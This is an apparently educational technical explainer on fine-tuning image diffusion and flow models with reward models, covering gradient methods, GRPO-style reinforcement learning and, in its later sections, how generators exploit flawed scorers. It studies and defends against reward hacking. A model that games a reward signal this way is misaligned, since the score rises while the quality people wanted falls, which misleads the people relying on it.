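Diffusion-DPO usually learns from stored pairs, which can be much older than the generator. A reward model can instead score new images as the generator makes them, and developers can use those scores to update the generator in two main ways. They can backpropagate the score through the image to the generator's weights, which works only if the scorer is differentiable. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score.

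### Tracing the score back through the image

A reward model such as PickScore is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how slightly raising any colour value in an image would change the score. It can also calculate how each of the generator's weights affects each colour value. For each weight, multiplying these two effects and adding the products over the whole image shows how to change the weight to raise the score.

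Training with the scorer's gradient is fast because it gets more information from each image than reinforcement learning does. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the gradient shows how the score changes with each of the 786,432 colour values, while reinforcement learning gets only a single number.

Raising a score by gradients requires a score that changes smoothly with the image and access to the scorer's inner workings. This rules out human votes, models that a company offers only through an online interface, and counts of objects such as cups, because a count jumps from two to three. An object detector's confidence does change smoothly, and Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used it to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from putting people in pictures of a farmers' market.

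DRaFT generates an image in 50 steps, scores it, and can trace the score back through all 50. AlignProp, another method from 2023, also goes back through every step, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). Going back through every step takes a lot of memory, and the gradients can explode. If each step magnified a small change by a factor of 1.2, 50 steps would magnify it about 9,000 times.

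Clark and colleagues got better results by sending the gradient back through only the last few steps, and using just the last step gave the best balance of reward and computation. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so updating them this way still changes the whole process. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image and repeats the last step, which gives a steadier gradient from the same image. The model then learns about twice as fast, with about 10% more computation per update.

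The ImageReward paper introduced ReFL, another way to avoid backpropagating through the long chain of denoising steps. ReFL stops at a random late step, has the generator predict the finished image directly, scores that prediction, and backpropagates from the score through that prediction alone.

In a test with 45 animal names as prompts, DRaFT raised an automated aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method. A longer run with three rewards also made images match their prompts better. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the original generator produced a correct image less than half the time, and the trained one almost always did.

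The gradient's precision also exposes flaws in the scorer quickly, because it pushes the generator toward whatever change raises the score most, even if no person would call it an improvement. Clark and colleagues showed this by rewarding a generator when an image classifier mistook its pictures of bears, dogs and mice for cats. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. When the reward was an aesthetic score, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical.

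The researchers' best remedy was to weaken the change after training. They had trained only a small set of added weights, so multiplying these by a number between zero and one gives a generator between the original and the fully trained version.

### SRPO and the noisier steps

DRaFT and ReFL mostly train the last denoising steps, which set texture and colour rather than layout. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train the early steps as well. ReFL's jump to a predicted final image works poorly there, because the prediction comes out blurred or distorted when the starting image is nearly all noise.

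Their solution starts with a finished image x and adds noise ε that they know exactly. The generator's own noise prediction, n, removes only a small amount Δ of it, and the known noise removes the rest:

x̂ = (x_t − Δ · n − (t − Δ) · ε) / (1 − t)

Here x_t is the noisy image, (1 − t) · x + t · ε, and x̂ is the recovered one. In the earlier example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.4. With t now at 0.9, the blend is −0.28. If the generator predicts noise of −0.3, relying entirely on that prediction gives a brightness of −0.1, too far from 0.8 to be useful. With Δ = 0.05, the result is 0.75. The scorer therefore receives a clear image, and its gradient still reaches the generator through n.

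The full method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted look (such as "realistic") added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted look, and uses the difference as the reward. If the scorer gives every reddish image an extra 0.02, both scores rise by 0.02 and the bias cancels out.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a method called SRPO, using the reward model HPSv2.1. Trained annotators rated the realism of 8.2% of the generator's images as excellent before training and 38.9% after, while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289. When SRPO's noise technique was used with the ordinary reward, the score rose to 0.294, but the share of images rated excellent for realism fell to 5.9%. The gain in realism therefore came from SRPO's change to the reward rather than from training the early steps.

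### Denoising as a series of choices

Like D3PO, reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a choice with a known probability, but it learns from the finished image's score instead of a preference between two images.

DDPO, from 2023, changes the weights in the direction

average of r(x₀, c) · [∇ log p(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) + … + ∇ log p(x₀ | x₁, c)]

where x_T is the starting noise, x₀ the finished image, c the prompt and r the reward. Each ∇ log p is the change in the weights that makes one step more likely. The formula, called the policy gradient, makes all the steps behind a high-scoring image more likely, in proportion to its score.

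For example, suppose the generator draws the brightness of one pixel at one step from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. One attempt draws 0.40 and leads to an image with a reward of 0.8, while another draws 0.20 and leads to a reward of 0.2. The gradient of log p with respect to the mean is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, which is 10 for the first attempt and −10 for the second. Multiplying these by the rewards gives 8 and −2. Their average is 3, so the mean should rise.

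That is also the slope of the reward, which rises by 0.6 over a brightness difference of 0.2. The method estimated the slope by trial and error, without differentiating the scorer. But in a real image, hundreds of thousands of values vary at once and share one score, so the estimate for each is very noisy and training needs many images. Clark and colleagues report that DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on the ten-point aesthetic scale.

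DPOK, also from 2023, adds a KL penalty to the same approach (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Do Less, Achieve More*). *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods became unstable beyond small sets of prompts, often fewer than 100. In that paper's test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.297, while ReFL raised it to 0.357.

### Why a flow sampler needs added noise

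Newer generators are mostly flow models, which normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image. Each step on that path has only one possible outcome, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to explore and no useful probability to raise or lower.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by adding fresh noise at every step during training. Simply adding noise would leave the images too noisy, so they also remove a little more of the old noise. With v as the predicted direction from image to noise and Δ as the size of the step, the next image is

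x − Δ · v − Δ · (σ²/2t) · n + σ · √Δ · ε

where n = x + (1 − t) · v is the generator's estimate of the noise already in the image, ε is the fresh noise and σ sets how much of it to add. The first two terms are the ordinary step. For small steps, the noise that the third term removes balances what the fourth adds, so the images at each stage have the same overall distribution as before.

For the pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the blend at t = 0.5 is 0.2 and v is −1.2. An ordinary step of 0.1 always gives 0.32. At the noise level that Liu and colleagues use, σ is 0.7 at this point, and the next value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22. The generator therefore produces brighter and darker versions, each with a known probability.

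Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. The researchers also cut the number of steps used to generate training images from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast. These images have blurred details and shifted colours, but comparing them still shows which choices work better. For testing, the generator uses 40 steps and no added noise.

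*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion and keeps the deterministic sampler, which is more efficient.

### Comparing images for the same prompt

Reward scores often aren't comparable between prompts. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO therefore use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language models that compares several images for one prompt. Each image's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

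For four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224:

| Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. Training on the raw rewards would have made the steps for all four images more likely, because all four rewards are positive.

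Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same four advantages as rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Scoring errors therefore matter even more late in training, when the scores for a prompt are closer together.

Developers often update the generator several times with one batch of images. To keep these updates from changing it too much, GRPO compares the current probability of each step with its probability when the generator made the image. If the limit is 20%, a step with a positive advantage stops contributing to the updates once its probability reaches 1.2 times the original value, and a step with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.8 times that value.

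Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty, which is easy to compute. Each step draws from a normal distribution with the same variance in the trained and base models, so the penalty is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out of DanceGRPO because they found it made little difference. Liu and colleagues found that training with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward, but that the penalty prevented most of the damage to image quality and variety.

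### What Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO achieved

Flow-GRPO used groups of 24 images to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate rewards. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, the accuracy of rendered text from 0.59 to 0.92, and the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. Within GenEval, the position score rose the most, from 0.24 to 0.99.

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, and the same detector provided both the reward and the final grade. Other tests suggest that part of the improvement carries over. In a separate run, the generator trained on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for left-right and similar relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but the score for textures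 fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with simpler methods that used image groups of the same size. One fine-tuned the generator on the best image in each group, another weighted images by reward, and a third applied DPO to the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO beat them all on both the GenEval and PickScore tasks. DPO with newly generated images came second, ahead of DPO with images from the original generator.

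DanceGRPO works in much the same way but gives all images for a prompt the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the noise added later. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, slightly above ReFL's 0.357. On FLUX.1-dev, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561.

Adding CLIP as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687 but lowered the HPSv2.1 score to 0.343. Because the two rewards have different scales, Xue and colleagues calculated an advantage for each and added the advantages rather than the raw scores.

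### DiffusionNFT learns from finished images

Flow-GRPO must store every intermediate image and can use only samplers with added noise. DiffusionNFT, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), needs only the finished images and their rewards. It adds noise to the images as in pre-training and trains the generator towards the better ones and away from the worse ones.

The method first turns each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for the prompt. If 0.3 above or below average is enough to reach the limits, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The loss for each noisy image is then

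r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the true direction from the image to the noise. The other two directions combine the prediction of the generator in training, v_new, with that of the version that made the images, v_old:

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new

With β = 1, v⁺ is the new prediction and v⁻ is its reflection across the old prediction. Suppose the true direction for a pixel is −1.2 and the old prediction was −1.0. For the best image, r is 1 and the loss is smallest when the new prediction is −1.2, as in ordinary training. For the worst image, r is 0 and the loss is smallest when the reflection is −1.2, which puts the new prediction at −0.8. For an average image, the best new prediction is still −1.0.

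A bad image therefore gives the generator a definite target, on the opposite side of the old prediction from that image. In Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, the loss can keep falling as the rejected image's error grows without limit. Zheng and colleagues also found the bad images essential, as rewards collapsed almost immediately when they trained only on the good ones.

In four tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds. Flow-GRPO reached 0.97 from the same start in 4,000 rounds, so DiffusionNFT's main advantage is speed. The starting score was low because classifier-free guidance was switched off. This technique runs the generator with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the original generator scores 0.63.

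The version trained only on GenEval rendered text with an accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.59 for the original with guidance. Training on five rewards in turn gave a more balanced generator, which scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. It also scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not one of the training rewards, compared with 0.85 for the original with guidance.

Zheng and colleagues also show that Flow-GRPO's reinforcement learning update approximates the gradient of the reward at a given step if a group of images shares the same noisy image up to that step and then branches. The estimate is noisier than ReFL's, but it uses the scores of fully generated images instead of a one-jump prediction.

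### Gains and computing costs

Shen and colleagues ran ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DanceGRPO and SRPO on the same generator, using their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. Their results appear below, along with Xue and colleagues' results for DDPO and DanceGRPO. Results for the other methods come from the methods' developers.

| Method | Base model | Training reward | Score before and after | Compute |
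|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.239 → 0.297 | – |
| ReFL | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.289 → 0.298 | 16 GPU-hours (H20) |
| DRaFT-LV | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.289 → 0.296 | 24 GPU-hours (H20) |
| SRPO | FLUX.1-dev | Difference between two HPSv2.1 scores | Excellent realism: 8.2% → 38.9% | 5.3 GPU-hours (H20) |
| DanceGRPO, Shen and colleagues' run | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.289 → 0.297 | 480 GPU-hours (H20) |
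| DanceGRPO, developers' run | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.304 → 0.372 | 32 H800 GPUs |
| DanceGRPO, developers' run | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.239 → 0.365 | 8 H800 GPUs |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.95 | 24 A800 GPUs, over 5,000 rounds |
| DiffusionNFT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.24 → 0.98 (0.63 with guidance before training) | About 1,000 rounds |

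In Shen and colleagues' runs, DanceGRPO reached almost the same score as DRaFT-LV and ReFL but used 20 to 30 times as much computation. DanceGRPO's developers, however, report a gain more than eight times as large as in those runs, on the same generator with the same reward model. Shen and colleagues may have stopped training much earlier, or the two teams may have tested differently, so the comparison with DRaFT-LV and ReFL is weak evidence of how high DanceGRPO can score with longer training.

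When the scorer is differentiable, the gradient methods usually need less compute. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT are more useful for rewards that have no usable gradient, such as GenEval's object counts and the accuracy of rendered text.

### One final score for many steps

In GRPO, every step behind an image gets the same advantage, so a malformed hand can lead to penalties for the steps that produced a good layout, as in D3PO. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many images, but that takes computation. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls the problem severe.

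One response, which Yan and colleagues propose in *Do Less, Achieve More*, is to train only on the middle denoising steps. At each step, their method, AdaScope, predicts the finished image and measures how well that prediction matches the prompt. Training starts at the step where this match stops changing erratically and ends where further denoising hardly raises the reward. The abstract reports a 59% cut in computation, but the introduction reports a cut to 59% of the original, so the reduction is either 59% or 41%.

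SGPO, a later method from the same lead author, gives the early and late steps different goals instead of skipping them. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward early steps for moving away from the starting noise, and middle steps for the final score and for trying varied options. The goal for late steps is to settle on a stable result. The paper reports 26.7% higher reward scores on average and 36.7% faster convergence.

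Other experiments support training less on the late steps. Shen and colleagues trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev, one on early steps, one on late steps and one on all steps. They then showed annotators an image from each version and asked which was the most oversaturated, smoothed or lacking in detail. Annotators most often picked the image from the version trained on late steps.

The case for skipping early steps is weaker. Xue and colleagues found that the first 30% of steps contributed most to learning, though training on those alone did worse than training on all of them. They chose to skip a random 40% of steps across the whole process. Anil and colleagues also got the best results from fine-tuning on selected images when they trained only the noisier, early steps. AdaScope might still train some of these steps, since it chooses its starting point by how settled the image is rather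 than by a fixed percentage.

Another option is to predict the final reward while the image is still noisy. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, turn a copy of the generator into a critic that does this. If the predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during one step and falls to 0.6 during the next, the first step probably helped and the second probably did harm.

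On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic raised the GenEval score to 0.976, compared with 0.962 for GRPO, while DDPO failed to train. The difference was larger with three rewards at once, with GenEval scores of 0.924 for the critic and 0.771 for GRPO. However, GRPO had the higher HPSv2.1 score in that test (0.339 against 0.313). With a critic, developers also need only one image per prompt, because the predicted reward replaces the group average. They can use the saved computation to train on a wider range of prompts.

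## When the generator exploits the reward

Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Suppose a generator has to draw a shop sign, and its reward comes from software that reads the text. The shop can turn into a noisy blur without lowering the reward, as long as the sign stays legible.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A reward is hackable if some generator with the highest possible average score does worse on the true goal than the base model, which is the generator before training. Nobody can measure the true goal directly, so researchers compare the training score with other scores, ask people to judge the images, or look at the images themselves.

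When a generator is trained to maximize reward minus a KL penalty, even a small difference in reward can make one image much more common than another. This happens whether the difference reflects real quality or a quirk of the scorer, so training can make the generator produce the worse of two images more often.

More accurate reward models don't necessarily prevent reward hacking. When Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with DiT-Reward and with HPSv3, visible hacking began around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became stiff and frontal, invented details accumulated, and the images drifted away from the prompt and towards styles the reward model scored highly.

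### Each reward leaves its own faults

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on different rewards and compared what went wrong. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, so the problem isn't limited to diffusion models.

When the reward was the preference score HPS, the images became vivid and then oversaturated, and the generator got worse at drawing the requested objects. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. When the reward came from an object detector, Grounding DINO, the generator made bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle. ORM, a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt, had much the same effect. Both rewards improved the match with the prompt but reduced variety and realism. Combining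 HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the colours were still too strong.

All four versions also drew things with broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one faulty image for the same prompt, and checked which one each scorer preferred:

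| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward, a VLM judge | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance. The detector got 58% because it usually gave both images the same score, since a racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket. When its scores did differ, the intact image scored higher 46 times out of 59. Training on HPS therefore gives the generator nearly random information about broken structure, while training on the detector mostly gives it none.

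ArtifactReward, the researchers' own scorer, needs no training of the underlying model. It asks an ordinary VLM with 7 billion parameters whether the image contains unrealistic faults, and uses the probability of "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as the score. If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.75. The wording of the question came from an automated search:

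1. Ask a simple question about about 200 images that people have sorted into sound and faulty ones.
2. Collect the images that the VLM gets wrong, and have a language model suggest why.
3. Have the language model rewrite the question accordingly, in several versions.
4. Keep the versions that predict the human labels best, and repeat.

One of the resulting questions lists lighting, placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80% accuracy would be too high if some images from this search were also in the test pairs.

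Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained again. The table shows realism on the benchmark WISE, as graded by GPT-4o, for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | 1 billion | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
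| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism rose in every case, but the aesthetic grade fell for the versions trained with HPS, probably because the colours were less intense. For the smaller model, it fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The match with the prompt changed much less.

The left half of the table shows that every reward raised the smaller model's realism above its starting level, even without ArtifactReward. On this measure, those runs don't meet He and colleagues' definition of hacking, despite the visible faults in the images. Training the larger model on HPS does meet it, because realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. However, GPT-4o may miss some of the same faults as the reward models.

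### When the images become alike

A generator can also earn high scores by making the same kind of good image every time. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse. Scoring images one at a time can't detect it, because each image may look fine on its own.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

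- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between all pairs of faces. Lower is better.
- **Styles.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated image, a program finds the most similar painting in a collection of real ones. The score estimates how much of the collection the generator would reach with unlimited images, divided by the same estimate for real paintings.
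- **Layouts.** The generator makes several images for one prompt, such as three boats on a white background. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and the score is one minus the average overlap between the boxes in different images.
- **Tones.** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three values across the images.

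Except for the layout test, the benchmark's tests measure whether the generator's images still change when the prompt asks for something different. A generator could do well on these tests and still draw nearly the same picture every time it is given the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward:

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Face similarity (lower is better) | Styles | Layouts | Tones | HPSv2.1 |
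|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

The two versions with the highest reward lost the most variety. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three-quarters, and its images looked much the same whether the prompt asked for Cubism or Baroque. When 20 human evaluators chose which of the five main versions best showed the requested range of tones, they picked the original 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

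D²-Align, the researchers' remedy, corrects the reward instead of limiting the training. HPSv2.1 compares a list of numbers for the image with a list e for the prompt, and it favours smooth, glossy images whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. They then looked for a more general correction than a single word. With the generator frozen, they trained a list of numbers b that shifts the prompt's list to

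(e − b) + 1.5 · [(e + b) − (e − b)]

which is e + 2b, apart from some rescaling. Training chose b so that the frozen generator's own images scored as high as possible. They then fixed b and trained the generator on the corrected reward.

Because b comes from the original generator's images, the corrected reward may partly measure resemblance to those images. That would make the method similar to the KL penalty, although Chen and colleagues present it as a way to remove the reward model's bias.

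D²-Align produced more varied images than the original on all four measures and also scored higher on HPSv2.1. In a separate study with 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators chose its image as the best of five 48.2% of the time. But D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

The last row of the table is a better test because only the reward differs from ordinary DanceGRPO. The correction restored the lost variety, but it also removed more than four-fifths of the gain in HPSv2.1. On several other measures, the corrected generator scored close to the original, with 1.677 against 1.670 on ImageReward and 0.641 against 0.663 on GenEval. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from changing the generator less.

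Other remedies reward variety directly. *ReNFT* (2026) describes DiverseGRPO, which sorts the images for a prompt into clusters and gives a bonus to those in small clusters. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DisCo, which penalises faces that look too much alike within a group portrait.

### Restraining only the suspicious images

The KL penalty is the standard defence. It needs an extra prediction from the base model at each training step, but its main drawback is slower learning, because it holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

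GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy. It compares the training reward with two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share it beats on the other two. Suppose an image with a perfectly spelled sign beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers. The difference is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. For an image that beats 95%, 90% and 80%, it is 0.10. GARDO penalizes only the images with the largest differences, about a tenth of the total.

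GARDO also replaces the base model with the current generator after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the two differ too much. Otherwise the penalty would grow as the generator improved and eventually stop it from learning.

To protect variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image for the same prompt. For example, if two images have advantages of 1.34 and 0.45 and distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the results are 0.134 and 0.135, so training encourages both about equally. Images with negative advantages don't benefit from being unusual, so training doesn't reward strange failures.

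The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and then measured it with other scorers:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
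| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. HPSv3 gives the fairest comparison, because GARDO uses ImageReward to select which images to penalise. On HPSv3, the generator trained with GARDO still scored slightly below the original, while the one trained with the ordinary penalty scored above it. Developers who can train for longer might therefore prefer the ordinary penalty.

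Replacing the base model may also weaken the protection over time, as the formula for repeated training predicts. GARDO's results on a text-rendering task are consistent with this, though the declines are small. Its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, and variety fell slightly too.

A strong KL penalty can also prevent a generator from learning new skills. He and colleagues trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten. The original generator drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. After training, the rate was 9% with a strong KL penalty, 28% with no penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

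GARDO's results were more mixed with DiffusionNFT, which learns from finished images. GARDO raised GenEval to 0.95 in 400 steps and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17, but variety fell from 21.8 to 14.6, only a little above the 11.8 without any penalty.

### Flattening the reward

Methods that follow the scorer's gradient can use a different defence. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel a panda. Similarly, a barely visible change to an image can sharply raise a reward model's score.

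Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward among nearby images. Searching all of them would be too slow, so it takes one small step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. To a first approximation, the result is

r(x) − ρ · (steepness of the reward at x)

With ρ = 0.01, an image with a reward of 0.8 and a steepness of 50 gets 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. An image with a reward of 0.7 and a steepness of 5 gets 0.65. The second image now ranks higher because its score depends less on tiny details. RSA-FT does the same with the generator's weights, shifting them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before it computes the update.

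The researchers first checked whether steepness is correlated with hacking. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, they measured the steepness of the reward and two scores not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. Steepness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are only suggestive, since two quantities that both change steadily during a run will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

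The training results are more direct evidence. AlignProp, which sends the gradient back through many denoising steps, lowered the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, AlignProp instead raised the PickScore to 21.53. The score used in training also rose more with RSA-FT, from 24.93 to 32.02, so RSA-FT doesn't work simply by slowing training.

RSA-FT helped much less on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3. When the model was trained with ReFL, its PickScore went from 22.40 to 22.37 with ordinary training and to 22.41 with RSA-FT. People also preferred the images made with RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim note that 17 evaluators are too few for a firm conclusion.

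Unlike GARDO, RSA-FT needs no additional scorers, but it has to calculate extra gradients for every update. In the form tested, it also requires a differentiable reward. It can only remove weak spots that depend on small changes. If a reward model gives every glossy image a high score, as HPSv2.1 tends to, the reward is flat across those images and RSA-FT has nothing to correct.

### Why adding rewards together may not be enough

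Another approach is to use several rewards, so that an image has to score well on more than one. This takes more computation for each image, and the results depend heavily on the combination. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2.1, DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than the original generator's, but its style score fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. When He and colleagues tried a mix of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward, the generator took much longer to learn to render text than it did with GARDO.

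*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, tests many reward combinations on FLUX.2-dev, a current generator with 32 billion parameters. Its preference reward comes from the Arena reward model, trained on about 5 million votes from the public leaderboard. The researchers removed votes from careless voters, then trained a VLM with 27 billion parameters on the remaining votes in a single pass. They also slightly varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour and added a little noise, so that the model would rely less on low-level features.

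Training on this reward alone kept raising the predicted preference, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The generator added generic decoration and left out more and more of what was in the prompt. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single score lets gains in beauty make up for losses in accuracy, and that beauty is easier to improve.

They therefore added a second reward, the checklist of dependent questions from their earlier work on Arena-T2I Hard. The checklist has about 18 questions for each of 10,000 prompts. This brought back the missing content, but a generator can also pass more questions by adding objects that make the answer obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam and put a solid wooden horse on the table.

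A third reward, for constraints, uses questions about what should be absent, such as whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. When this reward was used on every prompt, the generator removed too much and left some backgrounds plain white. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind a few flowers that the prompt didn't mention.

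The researchers solved this by having a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open according to the user's intent, and applying the constraint reward only to strict ones. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

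Before adding the three rewards, the method subtracts the batch average from each and divides by the standard deviation, so that all three have the same weight.

### Detectors that cancel reward

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 images on which their best version had failed and found two recurring hacks. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, for example on a napkin. It also produced photographs instead of other styles, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator.

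A VLM can detect garbled text from a single image. To detect the drift towards photographs, it compares the new image with one that the frozen base model made for the same prompt and picks the more photographic one. It compares each pair twice, with the image order swapped the second time. This detector is active only for prompts where a photographic look would be wrong.

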